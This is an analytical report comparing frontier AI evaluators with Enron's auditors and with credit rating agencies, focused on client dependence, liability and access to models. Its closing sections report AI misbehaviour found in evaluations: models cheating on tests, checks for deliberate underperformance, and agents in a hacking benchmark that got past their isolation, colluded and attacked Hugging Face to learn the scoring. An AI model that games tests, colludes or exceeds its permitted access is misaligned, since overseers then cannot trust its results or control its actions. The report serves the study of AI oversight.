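Arthur Andersen's Houston office, which audited Enron, may have been lenient with other clients too. *Did Houston clients of Arthur Andersen recognize publicly available bad news* compared the office's clients with Houston companies that used other large auditors, and found that the earnings of Andersen's clients were slower to reflect bad news. Enron's demands may have shaped habits across the office, or the office may have been lax with everyone regardless of Enron. If it was lax regardless, Enron's importance as a client explains less of what happened.

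### Small for the firm, large for the office

Andersen's worldwide revenue was more than $8 billion a year, so Enron supplied well under 1% of it. Enron's share of the Houston office's revenue must have been far larger. It would have been below 15% only if the office earned more than about $350 million a year, and below 10% only if it earned more than about $520 million. That $520 million is about 6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, which would be a lot for one city office. In Reynolds and Francis's data for 1996, the six largest firms had 499 American offices that audited listed companies, an average of more than 80 each.

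An office that lost a large client might have to dismiss staff and pay its partners less. The partner in charge could also lose influence within the firm or a chance of promotion. But all the firm's partners shared its reputation, so each would bear only a small part of the damage from a scandal.

A hypothetical firm shows how this can make a partner's interests differ from the firm's. It has 1,000 partners, who share any loss from a scandal equally. One client is worth $50 million to the firm, and the lead partner would lose $600,000 in pay if that client left. As in the earlier examples, the firm loses the client half the time when it reports a problem, and outsiders discover a hidden problem one time in ten. Discovery would cost the firm $1 billion.

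| | Whole firm | Lead partner |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the client leaves | $50 million | $600,000 |
| Expected cost of reporting | $25 million | $300,000 |
| Loss if outsiders discover a hidden problem | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Expected cost of hiding | $100 million | $100,000 |

The firm is much better off if the partner reports the problem, but the partner is better off hiding it. Hiding the problem would cost the partner as much as reporting it only if discovery cost the partner another $2 million, perhaps through dismissal and the end of a career.

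A firm can also give the decision to somebody whose pay does not depend on the client. Andersen's Professional Standards Group was a version of this, and Bass raised objections. But the group's advice did not bind the people who ran the Enron audit, and Enron could get Bass removed by complaining. An internal reviewer needs protection from client complaints as well as a separate source of pay.

The evidence on offices and individual partners is more relevant to AI evaluators than the evidence on whole accounting firms, because most evaluators are about the size of a single audit office or smaller. They have no worldwide firm behind them to absorb the loss of a client or to overrule a team that has grown too close to one.

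### What the studies found

Enron is one case, known because it ended in disaster. Researchers have looked for the same pattern across thousands of ordinary audits, mostly with two measures. The first is whether an auditor issues a *going-concern opinion*, a public warning that a company may not survive the next year. The second is the size of *discretionary accruals*. Accruals are the difference between a company's reported profit and the cash its business brought in, and the discretionary part is what ordinary business conditions do not explain. Large discretionary accruals suggest that managers had more freedom to shape reported profits.

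Reynolds and Francis found that auditors were somewhat stricter with clients that mattered more to the local office. Of 6,747 American companies in 1996, 2,439 had losses or were spending more cash than their business produced, and auditors issued warnings to 224 of these. They estimated that a client whose share of its office was ten percentage points larger had about 13% higher odds of receiving a warning. In a broader sample of 4,952 companies, the same increase was associated with discretionary accruals about 4% smaller than average. The result for warnings was statistically weaker than the result for accruals. They found no significant link with warnings when they measured each client's share of the whole firm instead of the office.

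In September 2000, Francis sent the paper to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which was considering a ban on consulting for audit clients. In his letter, he argued that depending on fees from large clients did not make auditors lenient, but acknowledged that the study was not about consulting. That year, Andersen earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it.

The study also provides little evidence about a client as dominant as Enron, because of how it measured importance. Reynolds and Francis did not have the fees, so they used the logarithm of each client's sales instead, which shrinks large differences. If an office audits one company with $100 billion in sales and 49 companies with $141 million each, the largest has more than 90% of the clients' combined sales but accounts for only 3% of the office on this measure. The measure depends heavily on how many clients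 an office has, and much less on whether one of them is far larger than the others.

Later studies used actual fees and found weaker evidence of any effect. Craswell, Stokes and Laughton (2002), in *Auditor independence and fee dependence*, studied Australia, where companies had to disclose what they paid their auditors. Dependence on a client's fees, whether for the national firm or the local office, did not affect auditors' willingness to issue a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts only with reservations. Chung and Kallapur (2003), in *Client Importance, Nonaudit Services, and Abnormal Accruals*, examined 1,871 clients of the five largest audit firms, using data for 2000. They compared each client's fees with its auditor's American revenue and with an estimate of the local office's revenue. Neither ratio had a statistically significant link with unexplained accruals. They also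 found no significant link among companies with weaker governance or more opportunity to manage their earnings, where pressure on the auditor should do more harm.

Such results make a large average effect less likely, but they do not rule out serious leniency at a few companies. Enron was a client of a "Big Five" firm in 2000, and one company like it would barely change an average over 1,871 companies. These studies also compare important clients with less important ones, so they would not detect it if auditors were somewhat lenient with everyone who pays them.

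The clearest evidence on why the results differ comes from China. Chen, Sun and Wu (2010), in *Client importance, institutional improvements, and audit quality in China*, tested whether a client's importance to the individual auditor was related to how often the auditor issued modified opinions, which contain a reservation or warning. From 1995 to 2000, auditors were less likely to issue one to an important client. From 2001 to 2004, after legal and regulatory changes had strengthened investors' position, they were more likely to do so. An analysis of regulators' penalties supported the same conclusion. At the office level, the earlier leniency appeared only in some versions of the analysis.

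The reversal fits the model's first prediction because auditors favoured their most important clients when they had little else to lose, and became stricter with them once leniency became riskier. Other things also changed in China around 2001, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show which reform mattered or rule out every other cause.

American auditors also seem to have become stricter after Enron. In *Does Client Importance Affect Auditor Independence at the Office Level?*, Li (2009) studied companies in financial distress and measured how much each contributed to its audit office's fees from listed clients. In 2001 this share had no significant link with going-concern opinions. In 2003, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had tightened the rules for auditors, they were more likely to issue these warnings to clients that contributed a larger share. Yang and Guan similarly found, in 1,605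 observations from 2002 and 2003, that auditors limited how far larger clients could use accruals to raise their reported income.

Studies of individual partners have had broadly similar results. Krishnan and Hossain (2017), in *Do Audit Partners Succumb to Pressure from Important Clients?*, used between 11,565 and 17,245 yearly observations of Australian companies from 2003 to 2015. Partners were more likely to issue going-concern opinions to clients that supplied a larger share of their fees, and those clients had smaller discretionary accruals. The study compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between companies. When the analysis included a client's importance to both the partner and the office, only its importance to the partner mattered.

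Krishnan and Hossain also found that, in a small part of their sample, partners' more important clients were more likely to meet or just beat an earnings target, which can be a sign that managers have adjusted the figures to reach it. They cite a study of Taiwan in which partners at smaller audit firms compromised for important clients, while partners at the largest firms did not.

Auditors may also behave differently when nobody can see their decisions. Chen, Li and Chi, in *Client importance and audit quality*, measured audit quality by audit adjustments, the unpublished corrections that an auditor makes to a company's figures during the audit. They found that partners in China gave important clients lower-quality audits. A going-concern opinion is public, so an auditor that fails to give one is exposed if the company soon goes bankrupt, whereas a correction that the auditor decided not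 to insist on may never come to light. The model therefore predicts more leniency over corrections, where the risk of exposure is lower.

Tepalagul and Lin (2015) reviewed articles published in nine journals between 1976 and 2013 and found mixed evidence on threats to auditor independence, including client importance. The evidence against consulting fees is somewhat stronger. *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality*, a meta-analysis, found that higher fees for work other than auditing were associated with lower-quality financial reports, although the underlying studies varied a good deal. Krishnan and Hossain likewise found fewer going-concern opinions and larger discretionary accruals where such work made up more of the audit firm's fees. An evaluator that also sells a developer advice or monitoring software may face more pressure than one that only tests its models.

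### When visibility protects an audit

Many studies find that auditors are neutral or strict with large clients. According to the reputation view, this is because a bad audit of a large client attracts more attention and bigger lawsuits. Large companies may also want a demanding audit to protect their own reputations. Reynolds and Francis cite a study by Wilson and Grimlund, which found that local offices responsible for audits the regulator judged deficient had more trouble keeping and attracting clients than the rest of their firm.

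Andersen's collapse partly supports this view, because its work for one famous client destroyed it. But the risk of collapse did not make Andersen speak up. The people in charge may have thought exposure unlikely, or cared more about losing Enron than about a risk they shared with thousands of colleagues. A client's visibility protects an audit only if the decision-makers expect to be found out and to suffer for it.

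Accountants had three sources of such pressure, and frontier AI evaluators have much less of each.

Investors could sue auditors for their losses. In the main Enron investors' case, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas listed settlements of $7.2 billion. Three banks paid $6.6 billion of this. Andersen paid $72.5 million and its international organisation paid $33.3 million, together about 1.5% of the total. Andersen's own payment was less than a year and a half of the fees Enron had paid it, partly because little of the firm was left by then. Even where the law is strict, investors cannot recover more than an auditor and its insurers have. An AI evaluator with a few dozen staff could pay little, and so far nobody has had a clear right to compensation from one.

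Listed companies must also publish accounts in a standard form, which outsiders can check against later events. Enron showed how much the detail in those accounts matters. Its notes on the partnerships in 1999 and 2000 ran to about a page each, and the Senate report called the 2000 version nearly unintelligible. In November 2001 Enron published nine much clearer pages about the partnerships. As the facts came out that autumn, investors and credit rating agencies reconsidered the company, and many investors sold their shares.

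Frontier developers publish reports on many of the models they release, but the reports have no common format. Users and independent researchers can test a released model, so they might discover within days that an evaluator overlooked an obvious danger. They cannot test models that a company uses only internally, or check its security and staff decisions. As evaluators move from testing products to auditing companies, more of their findings will concern things that nobody else can check.

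The third source of pressure is other clients, who can leave an auditor after a scandal. An evaluator that works mainly for two developers has few other clients. Its client concentration is also far outside the range that most of this evidence covers. The average client in Reynolds and Francis made up only about 8% of its audit office's clientele.

The leading frontier AI developers are among the most closely watched companies in the world, and a missed danger in one of their models would make headlines. This attention may make evaluators careful about public conclusions on released models. The accounting evidence gives less reason for confidence in their private decisions, such as which corrections to request in a draft or how hard to press for a missing record.

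### What the collapse cost

Andersen collapsed quickly, over its destruction of Enron documents rather than a bad audit. In January 2002 a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives (2002) held a hearing on the destruction, which Andersen itself had disclosed. On 15 June a jury found the firm guilty of obstructing justice, according to the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy's *Agreed Consent Order*. The firm went out of business and 28,000 employees lost their jobs, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight*. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

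This punishment came after Enron's investors and employees had lost their money. It also fell on thousands of people who had never worked on Enron. The threat of it had too little influence on the auditors who handled the account. Other auditors seem to have taken notice, since the American studies found them stricter with important clients over the next two years.

Andersen's collapse reduced the number of large accounting firms from five to four. A large company had fewer than four to choose from if one of them already sold it consulting or worked for a close competitor. But the surviving firms had the staff and offices to take over Andersen's clients, and some bought whole Andersen offices, so much of the expertise stayed in auditing.

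Frontier AI evaluation could absorb such a loss less easily. If only two evaluators could test well for a particular danger and one closed, its staff might go to the developers, and the other might not have enough people to take on its work. Developers would then face fewer independent tests, and the remaining evaluator's blind spots would matter more.

Scarcity also weakens the threat of punishment, because a regulator or donor may hesitate to ruin an evaluator that it cannot replace, and the evaluator will know this. In the earlier example with four equal clients, the evaluator needed an outside stake of 3.5 times the value of a client for reporting to be worthwhile. If those who control that stake would withdraw it after only half of the scandals they discover, it has to be twice as large, or 7 times the value of a client.

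Smaller penalties are easier to carry out in such a market. A regulator could bar the person who hid a finding, make the evaluator pay for another body to redo the work, or stop it from taking new clients for a year. Each would punish those responsible without closing the organisation. A penalty on the individual would also reach the lead partner in the example above, who had more to gain by staying silent than to lose if the firm was disgraced.

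## Credit rating agencies and the largest issuers of mortgage securities

The rating of mortgage securities is the closest historical match to frontier AI auditing, because a few credit rating agencies depended on a few large customers who paid them and held the data. A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay, and AAA is the highest grade. Companies chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, just as they chose and paid their accounting firms. Investors could sue an accounting firm that approved false accounts, but from 1982 to 2010 American rules exempted the main rating agencies from equivalent liability. In 2007 and 2008 the three dominant agencies, Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch, downgraded thousands of securities built from mortgages and other loans, some by as many as ten grades.

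### Three raters and their best customers

A bank, known as the issuer, can pool thousands of mortgages and sell investors securities backed by the borrowers' payments. It divides the securities into layers called tranches. Losses reach the bottom tranche first, so the top one can earn an AAA rating even if some borrowers default. The issuer wants as much of the deal as possible to be rated AAA because investors accept less interest on the safest securities.

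Investors paid for credit ratings until the 1970s, but all three big agencies now charge issuers, according to *Structured Debt Ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015). An agency typically received its fee only if it issued the rating, though it sometimes got a smaller sum for preliminary work. In the paper's sample of European and North American deals from 1999 to 2011, the top 5% of S&P's customers accounted for 1,800 of the 3,655 deals it rated, or 49%. At Moody's the share was 46%.

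This business was Moody's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008, according to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*. Efing and Hau quote a Justice Department lawsuit describing a 2004 S&P memorandum that gave "Client Value Managers", who looked after commercial relationships, a role in discussions of how S&P should assign ratings.

Regulation guaranteed demand for credit ratings. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to use ratings in its capital rules for securities firms, and its staff decided that ratings from the three dominant agencies would count. By June 2008 at least 44 SEC rules used ratings. The SEC approved only four more agencies in the 25 years after 1975, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). The original three still earned 91% of the industry's revenue in 2024.

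Having few competitors gave the three rating agencies little protection from pressure by large issuers. An issuer needed a rating, but rarely from all three, so each agency could lose a deal to the other two.

### Shopping for a rating

An issuer could show a deal to several agencies, learn roughly how each would rate it, and publish only the ratings it liked. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* models this practice in a market where investors cannot see which agencies an issuer has approached. An agency that lost a deal rarely published a detailed report on it, so investors usually did not learn of the less favourable opinion.

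Ratings shopping inflates published ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose a deal does not deserve AAA, and each agency has a 20% chance of wrongly giving it that grade. An issuer that must accept the first agency's rating gets AAA 20% of the time. If it can get ratings from three agencies and publish the best one, it gets AAA 49% of the time, assuming the agencies' mistakes are independent.

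*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models a market in which agencies can understate risk to attract business, issuers can choose to buy only the most favourable ratings, and some investors take ratings at face value. An agency that finds a deal weak can say so and lose the fee, because the issuer will not buy a bad rating. Or it can rate the deal as good, collect the fee and risk its reputation if the deal defaults. The false rating is valuable because trusting investors overpay for the securities, and the issuer can pass part of the gain to the agency.

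Suppose the fee is $600,000 and a default would cost the agency $10 million in future business. In a boom, when only 3% of weak deals default, a false rating has an expected cost of $300,000, so the agency still profits from issuing it. In a downturn, when 15% default, the expected cost rises to $1.5 million, which exceeds the fee. Bolton and colleagues likewise expect more ratings inflation in booms and when more investors trust ratings.

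They also show that competition between agencies can make the market less efficient, because it gives issuers more opportunity to shop for favorable ratings. Efing and Hau cite some evidence for this from Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, who found that agencies departed further from the results of their own computer models when competitive pressure was high. Licensing more AI evaluators could have the same drawback if developers are allowed to try several in private and publish only the most favorable report.

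### What the largest issuers received

*Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) shows that during the boom of 2004 to 2006, investors demanded higher yields on mortgage securities from large issuers than on similarly rated ones from small issuers. The prices of the large issuers' securities later fell further. If agencies had treated all issuers alike, an AAA security from a large issuer would have been as safe as one from a small issuer, and investors would have accepted the same interest on both. Investors seem to have suspected that agencies inflated large issuers' ratings, and the later losses suggest that they were right.

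Efing and Hau tested the ratings directly. Their main sample has 672 deals from 157 issuers, or 1,404 pairs of a deal and an agency that rated it. They converted each tranche's rating into the extra interest that investors typically required at that grade, and averaged this across the deal. A lower figure means a better rating. They then added up the value of all the securities the agency rated for that issuer in the six months before and after the deal.

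This measure differs between agencies for the same issuer. Bank of America, for example, gave S&P 76% more business than Fitch between 1999 and 2011. Efing and Hau could therefore test whether an issuer got better ratings from the agency it gave more business. This comparison removes the effect of any difference between issuers that affects all agencies equally, such as skill or reputation. They also controlled for late payments on the loans, guarantees, cash reserves and other signs of risk.

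Agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. Efing and Hau calculate that a one-standard-deviation increase in business, or about four times as much, went with a 41% improvement in the rating, worth about 4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of interest on an average deal. The 41% treats a change in logarithms as a percentage, and an exact conversion gives about 34%. On an average deal of about $2 billion, that would save the issuer roughly $700,000 a year if investors took the ratings at face value.

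The link was about 2.7 times as strong in 2004 to 2006 as in calmer years. It was also stronger for deals with many tranches, which outsiders find harder to check. It appeared at all three agencies, but was stronger at S&P and Fitch than at Moody's.

A simpler comparison of each agency's best customers with its whole clientele points the same way.

| | All deals | Top 10% of clients | Top 5% of clients |
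|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of the deal rated below AAA** | | | |
| Moody's | 33% | 26% | 25% |
| S&P | 35% | 28% | 27% |
| Fitch | 24% | 20% | 17% |
| **Loans at least 90 days late** | | | |
| Moody's | 1.24% | 1.44% | 1.55% |
| S&P | 1.60% | 1.90% | 2.19% |
| Fitch | 1.58% | 1.92% | 2.03% |

The rating agencies' best customers got AAA ratings on a larger share of each deal, although more of their borrowers were behind on payments and their deals carried less insurance.

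### Other explanations

The late payments, and the price falls that He and colleagues found, are evidence against the explanation that large issuers earned their ratings with better loans.

*Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) reports that the agencies also argued that inaccurate ratings were confined to securitised products and came from those products' complexity. S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government over their part in the crisis. Complexity can explain why ratings were too high in general, but not by itself why an agency's best customers did better than the rest. The findings of He and colleagues are more exposed than those of Efing and Hau to the objection that large issuers may have sold riskier loans in ways that agencies honestly missed, though investors apparently noticed something when they bought. An issuer's large market share also does not show how much a particular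 agency stood to lose.

Reverse causation is harder to exclude. Agencies use different methods, and one may honestly rate Spanish mortgages, for example, more favourably than others do. A Spanish bank would then give that agency more work because of its ratings, and the data would look much the same. Comparing the same issuer across agencies does not remove this possibility. Efing and Hau got similar results when they counted only business that came after the deal, but that business could be a reward for a good rating or the result of an honest difference in method. Honest disagreements are probably also larger on complex deals. The study is therefore convincing evidence that business and favourable ratings went together, but weaker evidence that agencies raised their ratings to win the business, though investors would have seen inflated ratings either way.

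The main sample is also mostly European, with only 52 North American deals. Efing and Hau found the same link in a larger sample of 4,337 deals, but about 80% of its observations lacked at least one of the risk measures. They also measured only how much agencies favoured some issuers over others, so their results would not capture any inflation common to all issuers' ratings.

Even with these doubts, the results differ from most of the American and Australian research on accountants, which found that they were neutral or strict with important clients. The model predicted such a difference between auditors that courts can punish and auditors with little else to lose. The industries also differ in how easily a client can carry out a threat to leave, since a company usually keeps its accountant for years, while an issuer can choose a new rater for every deal.

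### The agencies refuse liability

The United States tried to make rating agencies legally liable in the same way as accountants. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue experts whose work appears, with their consent, in the documents for a public sale of securities. The expert has to prove that it was careful. SEC Rule 436(g) had exempted the recognised agencies' ratings since 1982.

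In October 2009 the SEC asked for comments on ending the exemption. *Rating Agency Consents and Regulation AB* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2011) counts eleven published replies. Five came from employees or consultants of the four main agencies (the big three and the smaller DBRS), and all five opposed the change. Two lawyers writing for Moody's warned of "crushing liability". The supporters included CalPERS, then the largest public pension fund in the country, and a trade body for investment funds.

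The Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's main response to the financial crisis, abolished the exemption from 22 July 2010. The agencies then refused to let issuers state their ratings in sale documents. Another SEC rule, Regulation AB, required the sale documents for loan-backed securities to state any rating on which the sale depended, so issuers could not lawfully leave the ratings out. Public sales of these securities stopped on 22 July. Asset Securitization Report's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market* reported that a sale of car loans by Ford's finance company was among the deals affected.

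The halt lasted a day. That Thursday the SEC's staff sent Ford a "no-action letter", a statement that they would not recommend enforcement if issuers left out the ratings. It covered all issuers of such securities for six months. In November, in SEC's *Regulation AB Item 1120* (2010), the staff noted that the agencies still refused and extended the relief "pending further notice". The staff wrote that without the relief, issuers could not make registered sales and investors would lose the protections of registration. The relief was still in place in January 2022, when Americans for Financial Reform (2022) and other signatories asked the SEC to reverse it.

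A supplier can refuse a risk in this way if nobody can replace it and its customers cannot do without it. Any one agency could have taken the whole market by consenting alone, but none did. Competing for each issuer's business left the agencies in a weak position with issuers, but they could resist the SEC because they all wanted to avoid lawsuits.

Waiting also cost the agencies little income. Cross (2010), who headed the SEC division responsible, noted in *Statement Regarding the Registered Asset-Backed Securities Market* that few issuers were using the registered market at the time. The SEC was trying to protect a market that had barely recovered from the crisis.

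Cross added that the change should have little effect on ordinary corporate bonds, which had different rules on stating ratings. Issuers of those bonds could avoid the problem by leaving the rating out of the documents. Either way, the agencies kept selling ratings without accepting the liability, because it attached only to ratings that appeared with their consent.

The Massachusetts office argued that the SEC could instead have let agencies and issuers agree on a price for the new risk, or approved new agencies willing to accept it. That price might have been affordable. For example, if an agency charged $500,000 to rate a $1 billion deal and saw a 1-in-200 chance of having to pay $200 million in damages, its expected loss would be $1 million, and raising its fee to $1.5 million would offset it. The increase would be 0.1% of the deal, which some issuers might have paid to complete a sale.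 The office also pointed out that critics had predicted disaster when Section 11 was new, yet it produced no substantial recovery for 30 years. But the office was a critic of the SEC, and nobody knows how long the market would have stayed shut.

An AI evaluator would have more reason to refuse than Moody's had. An organisation with $10 million could not pay $200 million in damages, whatever fee it charged, so it would need insurance, a cap on damages or both before it could accept the work. If a law imposes full liability when only two or three bodies can test for a given danger, those bodies may decline the work, or a regulator may suspend the law to keep them in the market.

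### Data for agencies that nobody had hired

The second reform gave competing agencies access to deal data without changing how agencies were paid. Under Rule 17g-5, which applied from June 2010, an agency hired to rate a loan-backed deal had to list the deal on a website open to its competitors. The issuer had to post everything it gave the hired agency on another website at the same time. An agency that had not been hired could then use the same information to publish an unsolicited rating, so investors could see if it disagreed with the hired agency.

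Few unhired rating agencies seem to have used the websites that the SEC's rule required issuers to maintain. In 2018 two industry groups told the SEC that "very few" of these agencies had asked for access, according to the SEC's *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2019). The groups gave no count and relied on conversations with issuers, who may have wanted the rule gone. The SEC did not contradict them, and told its staff to study whether the rule was working.

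The terms of access may have discouraged agencies from looking at the data. According to DFIN (2023), a company that sells data services for these deals, an unhired agency that looked more than ten times a year had to rate at least 10% of the securities whose data it opened. An agency that looked at 50 deals would have had to rate five of them and keep those ratings up to date, all without pay. A harsh rating could also annoy an issuer that might otherwise have hired the agency next time.

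The data was also limited. The rule required issuers to share what they gave the hired agency, but not to post all material information, and agencies differed in how they handled recorded calls. An unhired rater could read the documents without having had the conversations that explained them.

Private Banker International reported that, according to the SEC's annual review for 2013, rating agencies were issuing more unsolicited commentary on ratings. Agencies may have chosen commentary because it costs less than a full rating, which they must maintain.

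Fulghieri and his co-authors had modelled unsolicited ratings as a source of strength for agencies. Rule 17g-5 gave agencies the information they needed to produce such ratings, but no funding for the work. Grant-funded AI evaluators have the opposite problem, since they can pay for their work but cannot see the systems without permission. A rule that gave them the same material as a developer's chosen evaluator might therefore achieve more than Rule 17g-5 did. It would have to cover staff interviews as well as documents, and it would need strict security, because a leaked model does more damage than a leaked list of mortgages.

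### The board that never assigned a rating

Under the third reform, which Senator Al Franken proposed, a board rather than the issuer would have chosen the rating agency for each new deal. Issuers would still have paid for the ratings, but they could not have shopped around or threatened to take their next deal to another agency.

Congress weakened the plan before passing it. The Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study the idea and then set up an assignment system unless it "determines an alternative system would better serve the public interest" (quoted in Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*). The Act gave the SEC two years to complete the study but set no deadline for the system.

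In December 2012, SEC staff published a report comparing a system for assigning rating agencies with changes to Rule 17g-5 and new ways of paying agencies. The staff recommended none of these. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, the next step should be a roundtable of supporters and critics. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) described the staff as wanting more research before any decision. In 2019 the SEC's rules still covered agencies that issuers had hired.

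Assignment would have been difficult partly because an agency that is sure of getting work has less reason to do it well. The board would have had to judge quality and give more deals to accurate agencies, and it would have had few to choose from because three firms produced nearly all ratings. The wording of the law also mattered. The liability provision took effect automatically, so the SEC had to act within hours to suspend it, whereas assignment would start only when the SEC wrote the rules, so issuers kept choosing their agencies as long as it delayed. The American experience therefore provides little evidence on whether assignment works, but researchers have tested this in a field experiment on pollution auditors in India.

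### Where the comparison with AI fails

Outsiders can eventually check credit ratings against defaults. If an agency predicts a 1% default rate and the true rate is 2%, a thousand rated securities will produce about 20 defaults instead of 10, provided the defaults are largely independent. AI evaluators publish far fewer reports, and the worst outcomes they look for may never have happened before. If five reports each put the risk of a serious accident at 1% and the true risk is 2%, the chance of no accident is about 90%, so years of safe releases would not show whether the evaluator was careful or lenient. Researchers were able to detect favouritism towards large issuers because they had thousands of comparable ratings. Similar favouritism in AI audits could stay hidden much longer.

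Credit ratings are also easy to compare, so issuers can easily shop for the most favourable one. AI evaluations have no common grade, and evaluators specialise, so a developer often cannot buy a second opinion. It can still commission several tests and publish only the reassuring results. Pressure on an AI evaluator is more likely to affect what it tests or how it words its report.

The largest difference is that issuers had to get ratings, whereas most developers can still release a model without an outside audit. Regulators and investment funds had written ratings into their rules, which kept the agencies in business even after their failures in the crisis. Evaluators are in a weaker position and could lose their role altogether after a mistake. Laws that make audits compulsory would give evaluators more power to resist a developer, but while evaluators remain scarce, these laws would also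 give them the power that the rating agencies used against the SEC in July 2010.

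## Access by private contract: OpenAI and its outside evaluators

Outside evaluators need OpenAI's permission both to test its unreleased models and to publish what they find, and private contracts set the terms of both. OpenAI's power over them is more direct than that of a mortgage issuer, which could suppress an unfavourable rating by declining to buy it.

### Permission to test and permission to publish

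OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside evaluators. Evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement so that OpenAI can share information it keeps from the public. They may use their work in non-commercial research and academic publications, but only after OpenAI reviews the text and approves it in writing. OpenAI writes that it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the approval clause does not limit OpenAI's grounds for refusing.

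The excerpts define confidential information to include the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement, so an evaluator needs permission even to describe the conditions under which it worked. One excerpt exempts results from a model's publicly released version. Results from an unreleased version stay confidential for two years, or longer if they contain a trade secret. Evaluators often test versions without the usual safeguards, which ordinary customers never get, so evaluators with deeper access need OpenAI's approval to disclose more of their findings.

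OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the results. It lists METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo's report on an earlier model, o1, among the publications it reviewed. OpenAI reviewed METR's report even though METR takes no payment.

METR can also test models without a developer's involvement. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two such evaluations from early 2025, both of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which lets anyone download them. An evaluator working without OpenAI's involvement can test OpenAI's leading models only after release, and only with the access any customer has.

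### What METR received, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI gave outside evaluators early versions of GPT-5 and some of its own test results. Evaluators testing for cyberattack and biological risks could try the model with and without safeguards. Others tested for scheming, which Apollo specialises in evaluating. Several evaluators could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, which can reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

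METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, and wrote in its progress report for that summer that the review had caught many cases of cheating but had also helped show that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of METR's questions, which made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Outsiders can seldom check such answers by questioning the model. When METR later judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement, it cited the lack of important changes to the model's architecture or training incentives, which is hard to confirm without the developer's word.

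METR (2026) reported in June 2026 that, for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had provided the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, the unedited chain of thought, a setup guide, and updated answers to a questionnaire. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reported that the model had the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model. METR's main measurement is the length of software task that a model can complete half the time. Its estimates for Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating, and it considered none of them reliable.

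*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common scale for describing such arrangements. It separates access to the model, information about it and time to test it, and sets out three levels, partly to define the "appropriate" access that a European code of practice calls for.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
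|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: ask questions and read the output | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: see some internal data, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | Releases with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: see all internal computations and retrain the model | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or when the release decision depends on the result |

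On this scale, METR had only black-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol. The railfree version and the chain of thought made its tests more informative, but METR still saw only the model's output. The questionnaire gave METR more than minimal information, so its access fell between the first two levels. OpenAI described the GPT-5.6 models as a meaningful step up in cybersecurity capability, and Charnock and colleagues suggest AL2 for releases of that kind.

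### Ways to withhold access without refusing it

A developer can limit an evaluation without turning the evaluator away, most simply by starting it late or keeping it short. Charnock and colleagues report that test periods range from less than a week to more than 20 working days, and that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, an evaluator can run its existing tests but has little time to design new ones or to fix and rerun a test that goes wrong.

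Usage limits can shorten a test further. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI at first let it process 40 million tokens a minute, and later 400 million. METR searched about 1,300 AI agent transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour. If the average transcript had 5 million tokens, the twelve searches would take about 32 hours at the first limit and just over three at the second. METR spent only six days at OpenAI, so the lower limit could have forced it to drop some searches.

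A developer may also replace the model during the test because training is still under way. If a new version arrives on the fourth day of a five-day test, the first three days of results apply to a version that nobody will use. The evaluator can repeat a few tests on the new version or publish the results with a warning.

Finally, a developer can narrow the questions its outside evaluators answer. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it tested how dangerous a malicious user could make it. It asked outside experts to review these tests instead of running their own, because few outsiders had the necessary computing infrastructure. OpenAI then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest, so readers could see the limits of the experts' role.

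Evaluators often cannot tell whether a company has a legitimate reason for restricting their access. After safety incidents during outside cybersecurity tests, OpenAI announced a review of how it handles requests for internet access and for lowered safeguards. Stricter rules might prevent harm, but they might also make the next evaluation less revealing.

Partial withholding can deter an evaluator from reporting almost as much as a threat to end the relationship. In the model's starting example, an evaluator that risks losing a client worth 1 faces an expected loss of 0.5 if it reports. If the developer would instead cut the value of access by half, and is 80% likely to do so because it would lose so little, the evaluator's expected loss is 0.4.

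### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which each agent must break into a program through a specified weakness. Some of the exercises were impossible. Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and many began working together to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the exercises were scored.

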